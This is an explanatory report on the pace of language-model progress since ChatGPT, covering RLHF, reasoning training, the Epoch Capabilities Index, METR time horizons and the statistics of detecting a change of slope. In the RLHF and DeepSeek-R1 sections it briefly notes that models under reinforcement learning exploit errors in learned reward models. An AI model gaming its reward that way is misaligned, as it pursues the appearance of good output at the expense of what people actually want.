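# How fast leading language models have improved since ChatGPT, and how far RLHF and reasoning training explain the changes of pace

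## Background: how the models are trained and what was released when

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI released one with a chat interface, called ChatGPT, in November 2022. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have released new models every few months, each with many test scores. Some readers of those scores say that progress has stalled, and others say that it has sped up. Both claims are about how much the best available model improves in a year, and whether that amount has changed.

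Have leading language models improved at one steady rate since 2022, or at different rates in different periods? If the rate varied, what changed between periods? To address the first question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, fitted eight types of curve to the same scores, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then compared how well each curve predicted models left out of the fit. Few tests span enough years for this comparison. Two scales that do are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one number, and the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR uses to express ability as the length of task a model can complete.

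No curve can settle what changed. For that one has to know what developers did to their models, and when.

### Pretraining

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model text, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token more probable. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of problem-solving, since all of these help with prediction.

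The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to about 300 billion tokens of training text.

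Pretraining produces a model that continues documents, which is awkward to use. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing prompts. This was a reasonable prediction, because a page with one writing prompt often has others.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer continues next-token training on those answers alone. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts.

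Good answers are slow to write, though, and most people can recognise one more easily than they can compose it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model, which yields between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A second network, the reward model, then learned to predict the choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training minimises

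loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over all the comparisons. Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l the other one, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is thus the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer. Equal scores mean even odds; a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88 per cent.

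From here on no person needs to read anything. The language model answers one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers likelier. The quantity it pushes up is

r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where π_RL is the probability that the model now gives to the answer y, and π_SFT the probability that it gave after supervised fine-tuning, before this stage began. The second term is the penalty for drifting. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start costs 2.3β, and the developer chooses β. Without some such brake the language model can wander off towards text that the reward model rates highly and that people dislike, because the reward model is only a stand-in for people and has seen only certain kinds of text. Ouyang and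 colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to preserve skills that the contractors' prompts did not exercise.

The human feedback is noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by almost the same procedure. In introducing it, OpenAI (2022) attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers' preference for long answers that look comprehensive, and said that this kind of training has "no source of truth".

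Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Together they used less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Reasoning training

Mathematics and programming do have a source of truth, or something close to it, and reasoning training exploits this. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first prominent model of the kind. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working that it writes before its answer, but gives almost no procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one four months later. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether, and repeated the following loop:

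1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, and instruct it to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
2. Sample 16 attempts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. Check each attempt automatically. A rule compares a mathematical answer with the known one; a compiler and a set of test cases judge a program. A second reward, of equal weight, goes to attempts that keep to the required format.
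4. Convert each reward into an advantage, A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. Adjust the parameters so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes likelier and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely, again with a limit on each step and a penalty for drifting.

Suppose that all 16 attempts follow the format and four reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer the correct attempts are, the larger the advantage each one gets. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already gets the right answer occasionally, which is probably one reason it came so late. Better pretraining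 can thus make reasoning training possible, so the two are not wholly separate causes of improvement.

DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with about 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. It didn't use learned reward models in this stage because it had found that a language model under large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit their errors.

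The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI added several stages for the main model, DeepSeek-R1: fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, reinforcement learning as before with a bonus for sticking to one language, more supervised fine-tuning on both reasoning and general text, and a final reinforcement learning run that added preference rewards for its last 400 steps. The preferences for helpfulness came from another DeepSeek model's judgments of paired answers, so "human feedback" was only partly an accurate name for this kind of training by then. Comparisons of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 therefore reflect these other changes as well as the effect of reasoning training.

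### Longer chains and inference compute

The chains of thought grow longer during training even though the reward does not directly depend on length. On hard problems, attempts that check the working, or try a second approach after the first fails, reach the right answer more often than attempts that go straight to a conclusion. Reinforcement makes every part of a successful attempt more likely, including the checks and detours. After thousands of updates, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens per question, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its output. The developer's settings also affect length. DeepSeek-AI initially capped attempts at 32,768 tokens, and the average length jumped when it doubled the cap at update 8,200.

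As a rule of thumb, a model like GPT-3, which uses all its parameters for each token, needs two FLOP per parameter to generate a token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. A 300-token reply therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP, and a 30,000-token chain from the same model takes about 10^16, a hundred times as much. The computation used to answer a prompt is called inference compute, as distinct from the compute used to train the model. Developers can increase inference compute by having the model produce longer chains, or by sampling many answers and keeping the most common or the best-rated. OpenAI tested o1 with 64 samples per problem and with 1,000.

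A reasoning model's score therefore depends on the setting used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the setting next to the model's name, as in "GPT-5 (high)" or "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)".

Epoch AI points out that three things changed within the same few months in 2024: developers scaled up inference compute, they used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and their models began to write out reasoning tokens. Any of these could have contributed to a change in scores around that time, so the cause is hard to identify.

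### The releases

Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI. The last column uses Epoch's rule for classifying models as reasoning or non-reasoning. The rule counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as reasoning and every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven named earlier models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

| Release | Model | Developer | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
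| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | no |
| 15 March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | no |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | no |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | no |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | no |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | no |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | no |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | yes |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | yes |
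| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | no |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | yes |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | Anthropic | yes |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | yes |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | yes |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | yes |

The last two are among the leading models of December 2026. Anthropic presented the first in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date of the second, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out only in September, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026).

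The public first met GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT in November 2022, but both the pretrained model and the use of RLHF were older. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying developers in early 2022, after more than a year in beta (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). It built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Not every GPT-3.5 model had RLHF. According to an account quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-002 had only supervised fine-tuning, on human demonstrations and highly rated model samples, while text-davinci-003, released the same week as ChatGPT, was trained with RLHF.

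Later release dates are more certain, but not completely. Epoch AI changed the date for Grok-3 mini, a small xAI model, from April to June 2025 between two of its data files. Some models also share a name. Anthropic released a second, different Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and DeepSeek released a second R1 in May 2025. A name given here without a date means the first version.

### Frontier, regime, plateau, breakpoint

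The frontier at a given date is the best score any released model has reached by then. A model that raises the frontier is state of the art on release. OpenAI uses "frontier" more loosely when it calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, since a company's top model doesn't have to beat everyone else's.

Take eight invented models on an invented scale.

| Month | Model | Score | Frontier |
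|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | B | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | C | 44 | 46 |
| 12 | D | 52 | 52 |
| 18 | E | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 24 | F | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 30 | G | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 36 | H | 70.5 | 70.5 |

Every model except C was state of the art on release. The series has three regimes, which are stretches of time over which the frontier rises at a roughly constant rate. The frontier rose by 12 points a year in the first regime, half a point in the second and 18 in the third. The breakpoints, the dates at which the fitted trend changes slope, fall at months 12 and 24. The middle regime is a plateau, meaning its slope is close to zero. New models still came out during it, each nominally the best yet, but they barely moved the frontier. Using only the first and last points of the series gives a rate of about 10 points a year, which doesn't match the rate in any of the three years.

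A jump changes the level of the scores without changing the slope. This would have happened if model D had scored 62 and its successors had continued from there at 12 points a year. Regimes also depend on the chosen scale, because a quantity that doubles every six months speeds up on a linear axis but follows a straight line on a logarithmic one.

Release dates also depend on what counts as a release. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). Two months later, it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Epoch AI leaves Mythos Preview out of its list. Including it could move any rise that Fable 5 shows two months earlier, which matters little over four years but more when looking for a breakpoint in early 2026.

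## Choosing a measure of capability

Unlike the eight invented models, real models rarely all have scores on a single scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers and evaluators run each new model on the benchmarks that are hard at the time, and they stop running the old ones once every new model passes. A four-year series therefore requires either a benchmark that stayed in use throughout or a scale built from several shorter-lived ones.

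### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can only rank models for which it is neither far too hard nor far too easy. As Epoch AI explains, bad and extremely bad models both score 0 per cent, while good and extremely good models all score close to 100. On multiple-choice tests with four options, the floor is 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The ceiling can be below 100 because some benchmarks contain errors. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models have reached its ceiling, which happens to most benchmarks within months or a few years.

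*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to distinguish between two models. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score very highly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading.

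The floor and the ceiling also bend the trend between them. Suppose that ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and that scores follow the usual S-curve:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Someone who looks at the first three years will report that progress is speeding up, and someone who looks at the last three will report that it is stalling, even though the pace never changed. Many claims that AI progress is speeding up or stalling have no better basis than this.

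### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The remedy is to work backwards from scores to ability. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, borrowed the idea from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university entrance tests. Their paper is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

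where σ is the logistic function, as in the reward model above. C_m is the model's ability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α_b is the benchmark's discrimination: when it is large, a small difference in ability makes a large difference in score, and the benchmark goes from floor to ceiling quickly.

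In exam statistics, the formula gives the probability of answering a single question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to the average score on a whole benchmark because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. An example with two invented tests and four invented models shows how.

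| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| W | 73% | not taken |
| X | 82% | 12% |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not taken | 88% |

If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1, a model's ability equals the log odds of its score on that test, which is 1.0 for W, 1.5 for X and 2.0 for Y. On the hard test, X has log odds of −2.0 and Y has −1.0. A difference of 0.5 in ability therefore corresponds to a difference of 1.0 in log odds, so the hard test's discrimination is 2. Y's score gives −1.0 = 2 × (2.0 − D), so the hard test's difficulty, D, is 2.5. Z has log odds of 2.0 on the hard test, which gives 2.0 = 2 × (C − 2.5), so Z's ability, C, is 3.5. Z is 2.5 units ahead of W, though the two have no test in common.

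The link is only as reliable as the scores of the models in the middle. If X, a weak model, had scored 15 per cent on the hard test instead of 12, the same arithmetic would put Z, the strongest model, at 4.0, a difference of half a unit.

With real data there are many such links, and they disagree slightly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings, and dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values, to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the scores together. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in ability over time would come from the scores.

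The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the discriminations. Ho and colleagues therefore pinned the scale to WinoGrande, with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. In these units GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The published ECI uses friendlier numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. So 0.84 of the paper's units make 20 ECI points, and the conversion is

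ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

GPT-4 scores 125 on the ECI. On WinoGrande itself, the formula gives σ(1.60) = 83 per cent for GPT-4 and σ(2.65) = 93 per cent for GPT-5. A gain of 25 ECI points over two and a half years therefore corresponds to a gain of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande, which was nearly saturated at the start.

Predictions based on one number per model account for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. The errors follow a pattern, with some Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several doing worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer that concentrates on code will therefore gain or lose ECI points depending on how many coding benchmarks are included. The mix of benchmarks is partly accidental, since splitting one into two similar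 halves would double its weight. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any model has yet scored well on them.

Each new score can slightly shift every other estimate, as happened with model X, so ECI values from different editions don't belong in the same series.

### The time horizon

An ECI of 140 has no meaning outside the index. METR wanted a unit people already understand, so it chose the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

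The test set has 170 tasks, all scored automatically. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between a second and half a minute, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data files are converted from one format to another and write a script that does the conversion. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

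To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR used more than 800 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks METR had no human attempts and relied on researchers' estimates.

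Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, with tools for running code. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

P(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) )

where t is the task's length in human time. The fit produces two numbers per model: β, which says how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and h, the length at which the predicted chance is exactly 50 per cent. That length is the time horizon. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in the place of ability and log t in the place of difficulty. The big difference is that a stopwatch supplies the difficulty, where Ho and colleagues had to infer it from the models' own scores.

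A hypothetical model completes 95 per cent of five-minute tasks, 73 per cent of 40-minute tasks and 27 per cent of tasks that take five hours and 20 minutes. Its log odds of success are about 3, 1 and −1, so they fall by 2 each time the task length increases eightfold, or doubles three times. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the log odds are zero. That is one and a half doublings beyond 40 minutes, or 40 × 2^1.5 = 113 minutes, close to the roughly 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues found for o3. An 80 per cent chance of success requires log odds of 1.39, which puts the 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes, about a quarter as long. The real models' 80 per cent horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50 per cent horizons, but grew at nearly the same rate.

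The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, when its estimated horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

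The people METR timed were new to each task, which also affects what its time horizons mean. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors repair METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that sits at a two-hour horizon because it takes a competent newcomer two hours might therefore take someone who knows the code only 10 or 20 minutes.

A constant error of this sort does not affect the growth rate. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertain human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time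 changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, METR may have put stronger people on the harder tasks, which would shorten the long times more than the short ones and could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026 METR put the method to a harder test, more or less by accident, by revising its suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and altered 53, for a new total of 228. The evaluators also moved to different software for running the models. They then re-estimated 14 models. These are five of the results, in minutes:

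| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new values lie inside the old confidence intervals, which were wide. But the values for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. METR's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. The estimated pace since 2023 therefore rose from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, although the models had not changed.

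The new software explains little of this. METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, and the horizons differed by three minutes at most. It attributes the shift mainly to the tasks, which probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

A reasonable revision of the tasks can change the measured doubling time by a fifth or a quarter, so a reported change of that size deserves little weight unless both figures come from the same suite. A halving deserves more weight because it is larger than the effect of such a revision.

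### Horizons above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the longest about 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. By early 2026 the best models were completing many of these long tasks.

Suppose a model completes 95 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. The fitted curve must be extended beyond the data to reach 50 per cent, which gives a horizon of 25 hours. If the model had completed 65 per cent of the 16-hour tasks, or one more task in a set of 20, the horizon would be 33 hours. If it had instead kept its 60 per cent but completed 99 per cent of the one-hour tasks, the curve would be steeper and the horizon would fall to 21 hours, even though the model had done better on short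 tasks and no worse on long ones.

Real estimates had reached this range by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take 16 months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and says that the benchmark is nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

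So the time horizon can also saturate. It lasted longer than an ordinary benchmark because its tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours.

METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) evaluates public models on capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

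A working week is about 40 hours, well over twice the old limit. That point shouldn't be added to the January series, because the January revision changed GPT-5's result by 55 per cent even though it altered the tasks much less. The 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also can't be compared with the earlier 131 or 89 days to show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either result seems hard to express in hours.

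### Do these scales have units?

A deeper objection is that even perfectly accurate numbers couldn't show an acceleration, because ability has no natural unit. Going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 30 to 40, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same rise in ability as going from 140 to 150.

How fast the time horizon seems to have grown depends on whether we measure growth in minutes or in doublings. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 106 minutes longer than GPT-5's, a gain 30 times as large as GPT-4's entire horizon of three and a half minutes. But that gain is only 0.6 of a doubling, compared with 5.9 doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both descriptions fit the data equally well.

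The ECI has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Its logistic function treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent as equal to a rise from 88 to 95 per cent on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose this function because it is simple and scores tend to follow S-curves. A different S-curve might fit about as well but would space the models differently.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line this assumption implies with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much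 easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their version also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried.

Leading models crossed the easy, flat stretch in the same months that progress is supposed to have sped up, which makes the speed-up harder to interpret. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of about an hour.

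But Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. When rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight line doesn't account for the flat stretch, so the published horizons misstate the minutes for models in that range but track ability rather well. The flat stretch therefore can't be what makes METR's trend bend upwards. Corrected horizons would rise sharply across that range and exaggerate the change in ability.

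Ability in this sense also has a definite unit. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, each additional unit adds the same amount to the log odds of success on every task in the suite, easy or hard. That makes it an interval scale, although it measures only success at these tasks, not how useful that success is. The ECI's unit is not quite as uniform, because its benchmarks differ in discrimination.

Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 on models held out of the fit. This agreement seems to support both scales, though they could share a flaw. Both link easy tests to hard ones, and hard tests tend to have more steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its log odds of success on a one-step task rise by 0.75. On a 20-step task where every step must succeed, its success rate rises from 12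 to 36 per cent and the log odds rise by 1.4, so the same improvement looks nearly twice as large. If the leading models moved from short problems to long ones at about the same time on both scales, both could show a speed-up caused only by the change of test.

The ECI has some protection against this, because Ho and colleagues estimate a separate discrimination for each benchmark. METR's curve has less, because it gives each model one slope for the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where the single-step tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. An index built on one fixed kind of task would help. Epoch AI made one from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, and found no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and the benchmark allows just five attempts and no outside tools. The result is therefore equally consistent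 with a flaw shared by the two indices and with a real speed-up limited to some kinds of task. The worry about the choice of scale still applies to any claim that rests only on the agreement between the two indices.

Some findings don't depend on how scores are spaced. A monotone rescaling, which is any relabelling of scores that keeps their order, doesn't change which model is best, which models were state of the art on release, or when. It also doesn't change how many months one developer took to match another's score. A period in which no model beats the record stays flat on every such scale.

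Slopes do not have this protection. In the invented series of the previous section, the seven record-setting models came out six months apart, so relabelling their scores 1 to 7 turns the plateau into a straight line. The relabelling is legitimate, but anyone who adopts it must hold that the step from 52 to 52.2 was as large as the step from 52.5 to 61.5. On actual tests, we can check that claim. If the first pair of models gets nearly the same tasks right and the second pair doesn't, few people will accept it.

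Weaker models offer another check, because a rescaling affects a given score the same way at any date. If the leading models speed up on passing 130 because of the scale, weaker models that reach 130 a year later should speed up there too. If the weaker models instead sped up at the same date as the leaders, while still at 115, and then passed 130 without changing pace, the scale is not the explanation.

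### Which measure for which question

Much of the disagreement about pace comes from using one measure to answer a question that suits another.

| Question | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress across many kinds of test changed pace since 2023? | ECI | Use one edition; check that new benchmarks aren't driving the change |
| Has progress on software tasks changed pace? | Logarithm of the time horizon | Use one version of the suite and values below 16 hours |
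| How long a software task can a model complete? | Time horizon in hours | Allow for an error of a factor of two or more; the hours are a newcomer's |
| How do the leading models of late 2026 compare on long tasks? | METR's November 2026 suite | Don't join its values to the January series |
| Is a new model better than the one it replaces? | Several benchmarks on which both score in the middle of the range | Use the same tools and the same inference compute for both |
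| How far is one developer behind another? | Months between the dates at which each reached the same score | Almost any unsaturated scale will do |
| Are models getting better at work that needs judgement? | Neither index | Both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers |

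## Building the frontier series and testing for a change of slope

Testing for a change of pace requires one edition of the ECI and long-established statistical methods. Epoch AI ran the test on an edition that covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and published the scores, so anyone can repeat it. The steps are to choose which models to include, fit a straight line and a line with one bend, decide whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters, and check how much the result depends on a few models.

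### Which models count

Epoch kept the 17 models that were state of the art on release. The last two columns show how many points each model scored above or below the two fits that follow.

| Date | Model | ECI | Against one line | Against two joined lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
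| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 | −6.0 | −2.5 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
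| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

The early scores are the least reliable. Epoch relaxed its usual entry rules to include models from before 2023, and even GPT-4's score has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Epoch also lists Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG as unreleased, so they fit poorly in a frontier of released models. A series limited to released models would start with InstructGPT (January 2022, score 104.6) and have 15 points.

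Record-setting models are only one possible choice of data. For its comparison of curves in April 2026, Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways:

- State of the art on release gives the kind of series in the table above.
- Named releases keeps the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. A flagship that disappointed stays in.
- Daily maximum has one point per day, the best score so far, so the series looks like a staircase.
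- Daily interpolated also has one point per day, but joins each record to the next with a straight line.

The choice between the daily maximum and interpolation matters because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the best model developers could release improves by a steady 12 points a year. With yearly releases, the best released model is on average six points behind what is possible, compared with half a point with monthly releases. Moving from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds an extra 5.5 points to the daily maximum, which makes the slope too steep while the change is under way. Interpolation removes this effect, but it makes the value for any given day depend on a model that came out later.

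Frequent releases also give a period more influence on the fit, because least squares weights every point equally. Eleven of the 17 models above came out from April 2024 onwards, compared with two in the previous two years.

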